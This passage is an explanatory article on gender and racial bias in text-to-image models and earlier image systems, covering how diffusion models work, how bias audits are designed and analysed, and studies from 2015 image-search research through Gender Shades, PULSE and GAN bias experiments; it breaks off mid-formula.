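# Bias in Text-to-Image Models and the History of Representational Harm Audits

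## What text-to-image models are and what a bias audit measures

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written description, called a prompt. The prompt seldom specifies everything the image has to show. For example, "a photo of a scientist" gives a job but no gender, skin colour or age, yet the person in the picture will appear to have all three. Over many pictures, the details the model fills in tend to follow social stereotypes, and this is what most researchers mean by bias in text-to-image models. They study it mainly through audits, which are systematic tests of a system's outputs, often done without access to its inner workings. Usually, an auditor gives the model a neutral prompt many times (one that names a role, trait or scene but not the person's group), labels the people who appear, and compares each group's share with some standard.

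### How a prompt becomes an image

Developers train these models largely on pictures from the web and their captions, often the "alt text" that a web page attaches to an image. LAION-400M is a public collection of some 400 million such pairs. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ran automatic detectors over the whole set and labelled the perceived gender and race of nearly 200 million people in it. These labels record how someone looks to a viewer or a classifier, not who they are. The classifier labelled about 42% of the people as men and 35% as women, with the rest unclear or mixed. Among images whose captions contained one of 63 crime-related words, men appeared 57% more often than in the set as a whole, and people perceived as Middle Eastern appeared about three times as often.

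To test how much of this reaches generated images, the same team had two early versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available model, generate images for thousands of social categories such as "sailor" or "client". They then compared the share of women in each category with the share among web images captioned with that word. A straight line fitted to the two sets of shares explained about 64% of the variation between categories. That is a strong link, though Stable Diffusion was trained on a larger sister collection, not on LAION-400M itself. The fit also does not show whether the model increases or reduces the skew in any given category.

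A network called a text encoder first turns the words of the prompt into embeddings, long lists of numbers that place related meanings close together. Developers usually train the encoder beforehand and leave it unchanged. A word that sounds neutral may not be neutral once encoded. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) tested CLIP, a widely used encoder, by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. "Firefighter" scored 0.971 against "male firefighter" and 0.919 against "female firefighter". In Stable Diffusion, *LightFair* (2025) found "CEO" closer to pictures of men and "nurse" closer to pictures of women. It also found that the network that then produces the image widened the difference.

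In a diffusion model, the commonest design in the audit literature, that network works by removing noise. During training, the software mixes a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$, as *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) sets out:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

The schedule $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls as the step number $t$ rises, so almost nothing of the image remains at the last step. The network learns to predict the noise from the mixture and the caption. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise, subtracts a little of the predicted noise, and repeats until an image is left. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so someone with the same seed, model, prompt and settings can repeat the run. A new seed gives a new picture, often with a different-looking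 person, so one image provides almost no evidence about a model's bias.

Perceived gender, the feature that auditors most often count, seems to take shape in a few steps near the start of denoising. *Critical windows* (2024) reports an experiment on 200 portraits of laboratory technicians from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The researchers added noise back to each finished portrait, removed it again, and checked whether CLIP still assigned the same gender. After 80 of 100 noising steps, it did so for more than 80% of the portraits. After 84 steps, agreement dropped to roughly half, about chance level.

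Many models, including Stable Diffusion, carry out these steps on a compressed version of the image and expand it at the end. In their survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) suspect that this compression discards skin tones and facial features that were rare in the training data. They infer this from how compression works and report no measurements.

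Guidance strength is a setting that controls how hard the prompt pulls on the image. At each step the network makes two noise predictions, one with the prompt $c$ and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the software combines them:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(\varnothing) + w\,\big(\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big)$$

With $w = 1$ this is the prediction for the prompt. A higher $w$ exaggerates the difference the prompt makes, so the images follow the prompt more closely but vary less. It can also amplify a slight gender skew. In idealised form, guidance weights each possible image by its fit to the prompt raised to the power $w$. Suppose that without a prompt the model generates men and women equally often, and that images of men fit "engineer" with a score of 0.6 and images of women with 0.4. At $w = 1$ women make up 40% of the engineers. At $w = 4$ they make up 0.4⁴ / (0.4⁴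 + 0.6⁴), or about 16%.

Real models also shift in this way, though less neatly. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance settings. On FLUX.2, a recent model from Black Forest Labs, the share of women differed by an average of 15.9 percentage points between the settings that gave the most and the fewest women. The researchers split the total skew into a model bias, present at a reference setting, and a guidance bias that appears as the user moves away from it. Stronger guidance increased the male majority in 96% of their tests for jobs that mostly men hold, but increased the female majority in only 40% for jobs that mostly women hold. They explain that the model leans towards women when it has no prompt, and the guidance formula subtracts that lean.

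Most people use these models through products that add their own filters and prompt edits. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model checks each request before generation begins, and a second model inspects the inputs and the finished image and can block either. Such filters can create a skew if they stop harmless requests about some groups more often than about others. Products can also silently edit the user's prompt before the image is generated, which is called prompt rewriting. Smith and colleagues describe systems that detect a neutral job title and add a randomly chosen descriptor, so that "doctor" might become "female doctor". This changes who appears in the images without changing the model. Prompts can also be elaborated for reasons unrelated to fairness. For example, the "thinking mode" described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026)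 uses reasoning and web search to develop a basic request.

Some products do not generate images by removing noise. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as part of the GPT-4o model itself, and OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* calls that model autoregressive, meaning that it produces its output piece by piece, each based on the ones before. OpenAI declined to name the method behind Images 2.0, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). An outsider who audits such a product tests the whole system and usually cannot tell which part produced a skew. OpenAI's own published tests for Images 2.5 cover sexual content, hate, violence and similar categories, but none of them counts who appears in response to a neutral prompt.

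### Allocative and representational harm

Calling a skewed share a harm requires an argument beyond the statistics. Most audits rely on the one in *The Problem With Bias*, a paper that Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach presented in 2017 at SIGCIS, a conference on the history of computing. The paper distinguishes two kinds of harm that a machine learning system can do to a group of people. Allocative harm is the withholding of a resource or opportunity, such as a job or a loan. Representational harm lies in how the system depicts the group, for example by stereotyping, demeaning or omitting it.

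That December, Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, presented the distinction to a much larger audience in a keynote at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference in Long Beach. The conference drew nearly 8,000 researchers, according to WIRED's *Artificial Intelligence Seeks an Ethical Conscience*. Gizmodo (2017) reported that her example of allocative harm was a bank's software that keeps refusing mortgages to women. Representational harm, she said, "can take place regardless of whether resources are being withheld", and she pointed to Google Photos, which had labelled Black people as gorillas.

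She also showed how one harm can lead to the other. Latanya Sweeney had found in 2013 that searches for names associated with Black people brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. The association is degrading in itself, and an employer who looks up an applicant may act on it. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) attributes a stronger claim to the keynote, that representational harm lies at the root of all allocative harm. This is much harder to establish than the Sweeney case, and an audit of image generators does not depend on it. Image generators rarely decide who gets a loan or a job, but they can influence other important decisions. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of police sketching a suspect with a model that tends to show "inmates" with dark skin.

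*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides representational harm into four types. The paper is about image tagging, in which software attaches words to pictures, but the types also apply fairly well to image generation, which produces pictures from words.

Stereotyping, the most familiar representational harm, means applying over-generalised beliefs about a group in a way that keeps the group in a lower position. Smith and colleagues cite a model that depicted "a person stealing" with dark skin, though the prompt didn't mention race. Demeaning a group means presenting its members as less worthy of respect. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) tested the ten most downloaded model variants on CivitAI, a site where users share modified image models, using the one-word prompts "woman" and "man" with the same seed. The women were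 mostly nude, while the men were often in professional dress. The difference is striking, but ten models and one seed are too few to reliably estimate how often this happens.

Erasing is the failure to recognise a group or things tied to its identity. In another case from the survey by Smith and colleagues, a product did this by answering the prompt "a person with bipolar disorder, photo" with a notice that the request might breach its content policy. Reifying means treating a social group as something natural and fixed that anyone can identify from a person's appearance. *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) examined a diffusion model's internal features and found that those for short hair and moustaches contributed to perceived gender. Any picture of a man needs some visible cues, but if a model relies on the same few every time, viewers may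 come to believe that those cues define what a man is.

Katzman and colleagues also consider the harm of denying people the chance to identify themselves. They class it as a harm to individuals that can cause the other four, whereas Wang, Barocas and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning*, count it as a fifth type. This harm is hard to apply to image generation because an invented person has no identity to declare, though a classifier with only the labels "man" and "woman" still leaves out every non-binary viewer.

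Wang and colleagues stress that harms of this kind are theoretical constructs. Auditors cannot measure them directly and must infer them from something observable, such as the number of women among generated scientists. That number is evidence about stereotyping and perhaps erasure, but it would not reveal the bias of a model that generates equal numbers of men and women and puts only the men in laboratory coats. A remedy for one harm can also cause another. Katzman and colleagues point out that forcing the outputs for different groups to match reduces stereotyping but may deny the part that group membership plays in people's lives, and so amount to erasure.

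### The four choices in an audit

An audit's designers have to choose the prompts, the number of images, the labelling method and the baseline. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,217 neutral prompts about everyday activities, objects and settings, and generated 200 images for each from five models. Software labelled the perceived gender of the people in the images. The researchers dropped images that showed nobody or that showed people of different genders, which left 2,293,295 out of some 3.2 million. This filter let them count each remaining image under one gender, but it also removed any evidence of how the models depict men and women together.

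Prompts limit what an audit can find, and auditors have used a narrow range of them. Of the 36 papers in the survey by Wan and colleagues, 32 dealt with gender, and 23 of those looked at occupations. Only six dealt with geography and culture. An auditor may also use counterfactual prompts, which differ in only one attribute, such as "man" and "woman", and compare the two sets of images. Wan and colleagues found that researchers label images using human annotators, face classifiers, and models that answer questions about a picture. All of these make mistakes, and they may make more of them for some groups than for others.

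Auditors compare a model's outputs with a baseline, and three baselines are common. The first is equal shares for every group, which means 50% women where the labels are binary. The second is labour statistics, which give each group's share of the workers in a job in a particular country. The third is the training data, which give each group's share in the images the model learned from. Amplification means that the outputs are more skewed than the chosen baseline, so the same model can amplify relative to one baseline and not to another. Researchers dispute which baseline is right, a problem Crawford had already raised in a 2017 talk when she asked "whose idea of neutrality is at work?"

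An invented example shows what the choice does. An auditor asks a model for 100 images of a scientist and labels 20 of the people as women. Suppose that women make up 48% of working scientists. The gap is 20 − 48, or −28 percentage points. Another hundred seeds would have given a slightly different count, and the standard error estimates the size of that variation. For a share $p$ among $n$ images it is

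$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{100}} = 0.04$$

or 4 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so from about 12% to 28%. The workforce share lies far outside it, and luck with the seeds is not a plausible explanation. With only ten images and two women, the standard error would have been nearly 13 points.

Against equal shares, the gap is −30 points, which hardly changes the conclusion because 48% and 50% are so close. If the model instead returned 48 women, it would match the workforce exactly and fall two points short of equality, too small a gap to distinguish from zero with 100 images. The auditor would need about 2,400 images to bring the margin of error down to two points. The choice of baseline matters much more in a trade where women hold 20% of the jobs, because 20 women in 100 images would match the workforce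 exactly but fall 30 points short of equal shares. If women made up 25% of the scientists in the training images, the original result of 20 women would be within sampling error of that share. The auditor would then have no good evidence of amplification relative to the training data, though the model would still be far below the other two baselines.

Sampling error reflects only the random choice of seeds, not mistakes in the labels, the wording of the prompt or the settings of the model. Kim and colleagues measured an average swing of 15.9 points on FLUX.2, about twice the margin of error in the example. Smith and colleagues found that many audits set a target without specifying how far a model can fall from it before it fails. One study they cite used a band of 5% around US workforce figures, and only 8 of 43 occupations fell inside it. With 100 images and a share near 20%, an auditor could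 not apply a five-point band with much confidence, because the margin of error alone is almost eight points.

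## Gender in image search results for occupations, 2015

Before text-to-image models existed, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) compared Google image search results for jobs with the people who actually do them, in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*. A search engine finds existing pictures instead of making new ones, but in both cases a user can type "engineer" and get pictures of people whose gender the word left open. In four studies, the researchers counted the men and women in search results, collected ratings of how those people came across, and tested whether the gender mix affected which picture people chose and what they believed about the job.

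### Counting who appears

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates the share of women in each of 535 occupations. Kay and his co-authors removed those without a usable search term, such as categories that combine several jobs ("musicians, singers, and related workers") and jobs whose everyday names are gendered ("tailor" and "seamstress"). They downloaded the top 100 Google image results for each of the remaining 96 occupations in late July 2013. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled each image with the number of people it showed and whether they were women, men, children or of unknown gender. The researchers used the majority label and discarded images without one.

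In a second round of cuts, the researchers reduced the list to 45 occupations. They dropped "dishwasher" because it mostly returned pictures of machines, and "baker" partly because it returned people with that surname. They dropped "firefighter" because the labellers reached a majority on only 64% of its images. Many showed dark silhouettes in uniform, which some labellers marked as male anyway. They also dropped "hairdresser" because the pictures usually included a client. They considered asking which person did the job, but labellers might have answered from a stereotype. The final 45 did not differ detectably from the full 535 in their shares of women or of ethnic groups, though a test with 45 occupations would miss small differences.

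For some occupations, the share of women in the image results differed widely from their share of the workforce. According to a University of Washington press release, women made up 11% of the people in the results for "CEO" but 27% of American CEOs, and 25% of the pictured authors but 56% of actual authors. Women were overrepresented among telemarketers, at 64% of those pictured and 50% of those in the job. For nearly half of the occupations, however, the two figures were within five percentage points of each other. Kay said he was surprised at how good the results were.

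To look for a pattern across occupations, the researchers fitted two curves. Let $p$ be the share of women in a job and $q$ their share in its search results:

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \log\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,(p - 0.5)$$

They treated the second, S-shaped curve as the sign of stereotype exaggeration, in which a mostly male job has an even higher share of men in its pictures. That curve fitted better, but the evidence for exaggeration is weak. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06, against 0.05), and the first curve also exaggerates whenever $b$ is greater than 1, which makes the comparison less decisive.

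There is stronger evidence that the results showed too few women overall. In the second model, $a$ gives the result for a job with equal numbers of men and women, and the estimate was −0.26, with a 95% interval from −0.45 to −0.07. The study reported this as about 45% women in the pictures, but the exact conversion is 43.5%, with an interval from 38.9% to 48.2%. This shortfall added to the exaggeration in jobs held mostly by men and roughly cancelled it out in jobs held mostly by women, where the share of women in the pictures was close to their share of the workforce. The study could not separate the effect of Google's ranking from that of the supply of pictures on the web, so either might have caused the skew.

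The occupation list became the standard design for auditing image generators because a job title makes a ready neutral prompt and a government has already counted the people who do the job. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) still compares 20 occupations with the same BLS series. It also illustrates a weakness of the method, since the prompt and the official category may not match. "Scientist" maps to a broad group that is 48% female, but women are about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists, and there is no way to tell which kind of scientist a generated image is supposed to show. Job titles also cover only part of life, so Girrbach and colleagues extended their prompts to everyday activities and objects.

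### How the pictures showed them

While collecting the images, the researchers noticed that many of the women in the results for "construction worker" were models in skimpy costumes and hard hats. In a simple tally by gender, these pictures would be counted as women in construction. For the second study, the researchers took the top eight images of men and the top eight of women for each job and had at least three people rate each image on eight adjectives, including "professional", "competent", "sexy" and "inappropriate". Raters judged the people pictured as slightly more professional, competent and trustworthy, and slightly less inappropriate and provocative, when their gender matched the majority in the job.

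This result has two possible explanations, and the study could not distinguish between them. The pictures of people in the minority may have been less professional, as the pictures of construction workers suggest. The raters may also have judged an ordinary picture of a male nurse more harshly because he went against their expectations. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed pictures that differed only in gender, which a search engine doesn't supply.

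The study measured both who appears and how they are shown. Most later audits measured only who appears, which takes much less work once software can label gender. *Representativeness and face-ism*, another audit of image search, measured both. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, call the two "representational" and "presentational" bias and found both in three popular image generators. Recent audits of posture and activity also examine how people are shown.

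### Which picture people choose

Skewed search results matter more if people repeat the skew when they choose images. In the third study, participants saw pages of eight real search results, rearranged to show anything from no women to all women, and picked one image to illustrate the job in an imaginary business presentation. They tended to pick someone of the gender that dominates the job. According to the model's coefficients, an image's odds of selection roughly doubled as its gender's share of the workforce rose from 10% to 90%. The model already controlled for the adjective ratings, so the less professional look of some pictures does not easily explain this. Participants showed no general preference for men or for women. They also rated a page higher when its gender mix leaned the same way as the job's.

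Gao, Xia and Zhong (2025), in *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content*, studied the same question for AI images in five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults. People made fewer biased choices when fewer of the available images were stereotyped. Making them aware of the problem reduced biased choices less reliably, and did not stop them from choosing stereotypes that seemed harmless.

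Kay and his co-authors saw a conflict for search engine designers, who could exaggerate the stereotype, match the workforce or show equal numbers of men and women. Exaggerating the stereotype might please users most in the short run, and showing equal numbers might please them least. The researchers declined to recommend any of the three.

### What a page of results does to an estimate

For the fourth study, participants estimated the percentage of women in various jobs. Questions about prestige, education and growth served as distractions. Two weeks later, the participants looked at a manipulated page for the same job and estimated again. Their first estimates were quite accurate, with the labour statistics explaining about 72% of the variation. The second estimates followed this formula on average:

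$$\text{new estimate} = 0.074 + 0.803 \times \text{old estimate} + 0.070 \times \text{share of women on the page}$$

The last coefficient is the source of the often repeated figure of 7%, which *Representativeness and face-ism* gives as the amount by which search results can shift perceptions. The coefficient is a weight, so a seven-point difference arises only between the two most extreme pages possible. Someone whose old estimate was 40% would move to about 39.5% after a page showing only men and to about 46.5% after a page showing only women. In the real results for "CEO", the share of women was 16 points below their share of the occupation, which by this formula would lower a viewer's estimate by about one point.

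A one-point shift from one page of search results is very small. The researchers appealed to cultivation theory, which holds that many small exposures to television gradually shape people's picture of the world. They may be right, but they measured the effect only once, immediately after people saw the page, so their experiment can't show whether the effects of repeated exposure add up, level off or fade.

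### Later experiments on viewers

Prior knowledge probably kept the effect small, since most people have some idea who works as a nurse or an engineer. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, chose jobs that few Americans have heard of, such as peruker (a wigmaker) and lapidary (a gem cutter). They based the gender mix on their test pages on real searches. When they searched Google Images for "person" in the languages of 52 countries, the share of men tended to be higher in countries with greater gender inequality. Men made up about 90% of the results in Hungary and Turkey and about 50% in Iceland and Finland.

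In the first experiment, 130 US participants saw pages of image results that were either gender-balanced or 90% men. After a balanced page, 58% of answers named a woman as the more likely holder of the job, compared with 31% after a page with 90% men. Participants then chose between a male and a female applicant, and the balanced pages raised the share choosing the woman by about 25 percentage points (95% interval, 16 to 33). A later experiment with 128 people compared pages of 90% men with pages of 70% women and found a somewhat larger effect on hiring.

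These effects are many times larger than the one in the 2015 study, but the conditions were unusually favourable to finding an effect. Participants who have never heard of a peruker have almost no information except the page, and can reasonably treat it as evidence about who does the job. The hiring decision was also imaginary and came straight after the pictures. In the first experiment, the male-heavy pages did not significantly change people's views, since most had already pictured a man, so the difference between the groups came mainly from the balanced pages. In another experiment, with 137 people, male-heavy pages did push answers further towards men, but only about a third as much as female-heavy pages pushed them towards women.

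Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, returned to familiar jobs and unaltered search results. They first compared Google Images with labour statistics for 685 occupations, on a scale from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men). The workforce averaged 0.08 and the images 0.15, or roughly 46% women in the jobs and 42.5% in the images. As in 2015, the images underrepresented women relative to the workforce.

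In their experiment, 423 Americans each looked up 22 occupations. One group searched for images, another searched Google News for written descriptions, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Participants then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men. On a scale from 0 to 1, these associations were on average 0.06 stronger in the image group than in either of the others. This gives better evidence than the earlier experiments did that unmanipulated results can strengthen a stereotype, but the average effect is again small. The difference was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", whose average rating was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

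The participants also took an implicit association test, which times how quickly people sort words when two categories, such as male words and science words, share a key. People who link men with science should sort faster with that pairing than with the reverse. The image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group, and a difference was still detectable three days later. The difference between the image and text groups was 0.05 and not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Psychologists disagree about how reliable the test is, and Guilbeault and his co-authors call these results only suggestive.

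*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with generated images, which none of the experiments above used. Participants saw six faces from Stable Diffusion XL or from versions that the researchers had adjusted to give more varied results. Across the four experiments, they estimated the percentage of white people in a profession, of men in a profession, of Middle Eastern men with beards, and of Middle Eastern women who cover their heads. The comparison group for each question was 135 people who saw no pictures. The varied faces lowered the estimates in all four experiments. The uniform faces raised them in three, but six white faces did not significantly change the estimated share of white people. Whether the researchers attributed the pictures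 to AI or to an artist made no significant difference.

AlDahoul and his co-authors count a lower estimate as less bias, which is debatable because a lower estimate is not always more accurate. In their varied set, only one chef in six was white, far below the white share of the US workforce. The result shows that six pictures can change an estimate, but not that they make it more accurate.

Sim, Brigham and colleagues, in *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans’ Implicit Bias* (2025), came closest to reproducing the experience of using an image generator. Across three studies, 1,881 participants chose prompts from a menu and saw four images for each, all made beforehand with Stable Diffusion XL. For 12 occupations, the researchers varied how many of the four people had the gender stereotypically associated with the job. An implicit association test then measured how strongly participants linked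 men with brilliance. The table gives the average scores, with higher scores indicating a stronger link.

| What participants saw | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and animals only | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| No images at all | – | 0.18 | – |
| Four of four stereotyped | 0.18 | – | – |
| Three stereotyped, the fourth picked at random | 0.15 | – | – |
| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
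| Four of four against the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped images did not increase the bias. In the first study, images that contradicted the stereotype reduced it by 0.29 standard deviations compared with the group that saw only objects and animals, but stated beliefs about gender and brilliance did not change. In the second study, the reduction in bias was barely significant compared with the group that saw no images (p = 0.049) and not significant compared with the group that saw objects and animals. In the third, it disappeared. Frequent users of image generators reported more sexist attitudes, but this correlation may arise because people with such attitudes use the tools more.

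The evidence that stereotyped pictures change what viewers think is stronger for estimates and stated associations than for implicit bias, and the effects on familiar jobs are small. Several of the experiments also found that pictures that contradict the stereotype affected people more than pictures that match it. One plausible reason is that most adults already hold the stereotype, so they learn nothing new from another picture of a male physicist. If so, brief experiments on adults will tend to miss whatever part pictures played in forming the stereotype.

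In their third study, Sim and her co-authors also asked participants which policy an image generator should follow, a choice similar to the one the 2015 study had left to designers. Of the participants, 44% wanted images that match the real shares of women and men in each job, and 32% wanted equal numbers. Only 4% wanted images that go against the stereotype, the one kind that had reduced implicit bias in any of the three studies.

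## Race and gender in face generators before text prompts, 2018 to 2022

The 2015 study of image search compared women with men, so it could not show whether Black women fared worse than white women. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited commercial software that labels the person in a photo as male or female, and broke down the results by both gender and skin type. Although this software does not generate images, the audit influenced later tests of image generators. Many of those tests use similar software to count the men and women in generated pictures.

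### Gender Shades and its follow-up

An overall accuracy score can hide failures on a small group. In IJB-A, a set of test photos from a US government agency, women with darker skin made up 4.4% of the people. A classifier could mislabel all of them and still be right more than 95% of the time. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries where women held a large share of the seats, from two regions with very different typical skin colours. Women with darker skin made up 21.3% of the new set, and men with lighter skin, still the largest group, made up 30.3%.

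The researchers labelled skin type instead of race because racial categories vary between countries and over time, and because skin colour varies widely within each category. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, six skin types that dermatologists use to assess skin cancer risk. A dermatologist assigned the final labels. The researchers then merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker", because a label based on a photo can easily be off by one type. The scale is coarse for darker skin, since three of its six types can apply to people seen as white.

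In April and May 2017, they ran the portraits through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. The table shows what share of each group the classifiers mislabelled.

| Classifier | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

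The Face++ results show why the audit had to consider gender and skin type together. Face++ mislabelled 16.5% of the people with darker skin but only 0.7% of the men in that group, so nearly all of these errors were on women.

The African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, so picture quality might have explained the errors. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were comparable to the European ones and skin type varied most. Microsoft's classifier mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and nobody else. Picture quality is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though only about 27 of the South Africans were women with lighter skin. The check doesn't prove that skin colour itself caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that it may correlate with face shapes or styles of gender presentation that were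 rare in the training photos. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites a later analysis in which skin type had a minimal effect.

Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019) tested whether naming the companies in the first audit had made them improve. All three had released updates within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, mislabelled 31.37% and 22.50% of the same group. This suggests that publicity works, but the first audit gave no figures for Amazon and Kairos, so it is unclear whether they had improved any less. Progress on one set of portraits may also not carry over to others. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) found that classifiers from Amazon and Microsoft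 were still least accurate for African-American women in a different collection of photos.

Audits of image generators adopted the practice of breaking results down by gender and skin colour together, and often of naming the products. They could not adopt the error rate, because an auditor can check a label against the name and title of a real person, such as a member of parliament, but a generated face depicts no real person.

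### PULSE and the blurred photo of Obama

The best face generators of the time were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which pair two competing networks. A generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator learns to tell those pictures from real photos. The generator improves by learning to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. StyleGAN, NVIDIA's GAN, was trained on FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 portraits from the photo site Flickr.

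Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, used StyleGAN to turn blurred faces into sharp ones. Their method does not recover the original face. It searches for random numbers $z$ from which the generator $G$ makes a face that matches the blurred picture $I$ when shrunk to the same size:

$$\lVert DS(G(z)) - I \rVert \le \epsilon$$

Here $DS$ is the shrinking step and $\epsilon$ is the largest mismatch allowed. At the most extreme setting, the method expands a 16 by 16 pixel picture to 1024 by 1024, so each original pixel corresponds to 4,096 new ones. Many different faces can meet the condition, and the user gets whichever one the search finds.

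On 20 June 2020, a Twitter user posted an image of a white man that the system had generated from a pixelated photo of Barack Obama. Pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also produced faces that looked white, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020). Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, blamed the training photos. In tweets that The Gradient collected, he predicted that the same system would make everyone look African if trained on faces from Senegal. Gebru replied that people "can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias". LeCun later listed other possible causes of bias, including a model's architecture, training objective and deployment, but maintained that in this case it came from the data.

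The argument confused why the software produced white faces with why its makers had not noticed. LeCun addressed only the software. Gebru made a broader point in a tutorial quoted by VentureBeat, saying that fairness "is about society as well". Deborah Raji, who co-wrote the follow-up to Gender Shades, told The Verge that the failure to test for this bias was negligent.

Menon and colleagues then tested several explanations and added the results to their paper. Neither changing the size of the region searched nor restarting the search from many random points made an apparent difference. The search found a match for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and 90.2% of Latino faces, with 100 photos per group. White faces were also among the harder ones to match, so failed searches cannot easily explain the result. This left StyleGAN itself as the remaining explanation, and an earlier analysis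 that the team cites had classed 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces as white and 10.1% as Black.

Mario Klingemann, an artist who works with AI, blamed PULSE's search method instead. He got more non-white faces for the same Obama picture from the same StyleGAN by starting the search in different places. The Duke team published no figures for its own restarts, and Klingemann posted only a few pictures, so the disagreement is unresolved. The team also did not train a new generator on other faces, which would have tested LeCun's prediction directly.

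The training photos are probably the main reason PULSE produced white faces so often. The researchers seem to have missed the problem because they had evaluated PULSE on CelebA HQ, a set of celebrity portraits that was the field's accepted benchmark. Almost 90% of the people in it were white, and the search had never failed on it.

### Whether GANs exaggerate the skew in their training faces

LeCun's prediction assumes that a generator reproduces the mix of faces it learned from. A GAN can do worse through mode collapse, a fault in which the generator produces only some of the kinds of picture in its training data. The discriminator trains on few examples of a rare kind of face, so the generator gets little feedback on how to make one.

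For *Imperfect ImaGANation*, Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) trained two GANs on 17,245 headshots of engineering professors at US universities. Crowdworkers judged 20% of a sample of the real faces to be mostly feminine and 24% to be non-white. Among the faces generated by DCGAN, an older and widely used design, these shares fell to 6.67% and 1.33%. Among those generated by ProGAN, a newer design, the non-white share fell to 11.33%, but the share of feminine faces did not fall significantly.

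The samples were small. The reported percentages and significance tests are consistent with 50 real headshots and 150 generated ones per model, so DCGAN's non-white share would be two faces out of 150. That drop from the real headshots is still far too large to be chance. The evidence for ProGAN is weaker, because the same test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.014, not the 0.001 in the paper. The researchers also ran 5,000 images from each source through Microsoft's gender classifier, which labeled 16.5% of the real headshots as women, compared with 14.8% of ProGAN's images and 11.8% of DCGAN's.

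The researchers also examined software that alters existing photos. A Snapchat lens lightened the skin of five of six women of colour by one shade and had no consistent effect on six white women. The researchers say that firm conclusions would need a more rigorous study.

Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a later version of StyleGAN, on three sets of 12,000 faces that were 80%, 50% or 20% Black, with the rest white. Crowdworkers then labelled the perceived race of 1,000 generated faces from each model. In all three cases, the racial mix matched the training data within sampling error. For a group with a 20% share, that error is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so a collapse like the one in DCGAN would have been obvious. The result supports LeCun's prediction about what a generator learns, although the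 team did not run these models through PULSE.

The same study found that a common setting does exaggerate the skew. Truncation makes generated faces more realistic by moving them towards the average face. If $w$ is the list of numbers that determines a face and $\bar{w}$ is the average of such lists, the software uses

$$w' = \bar{w} + \gamma\,(w - \bar{w})$$

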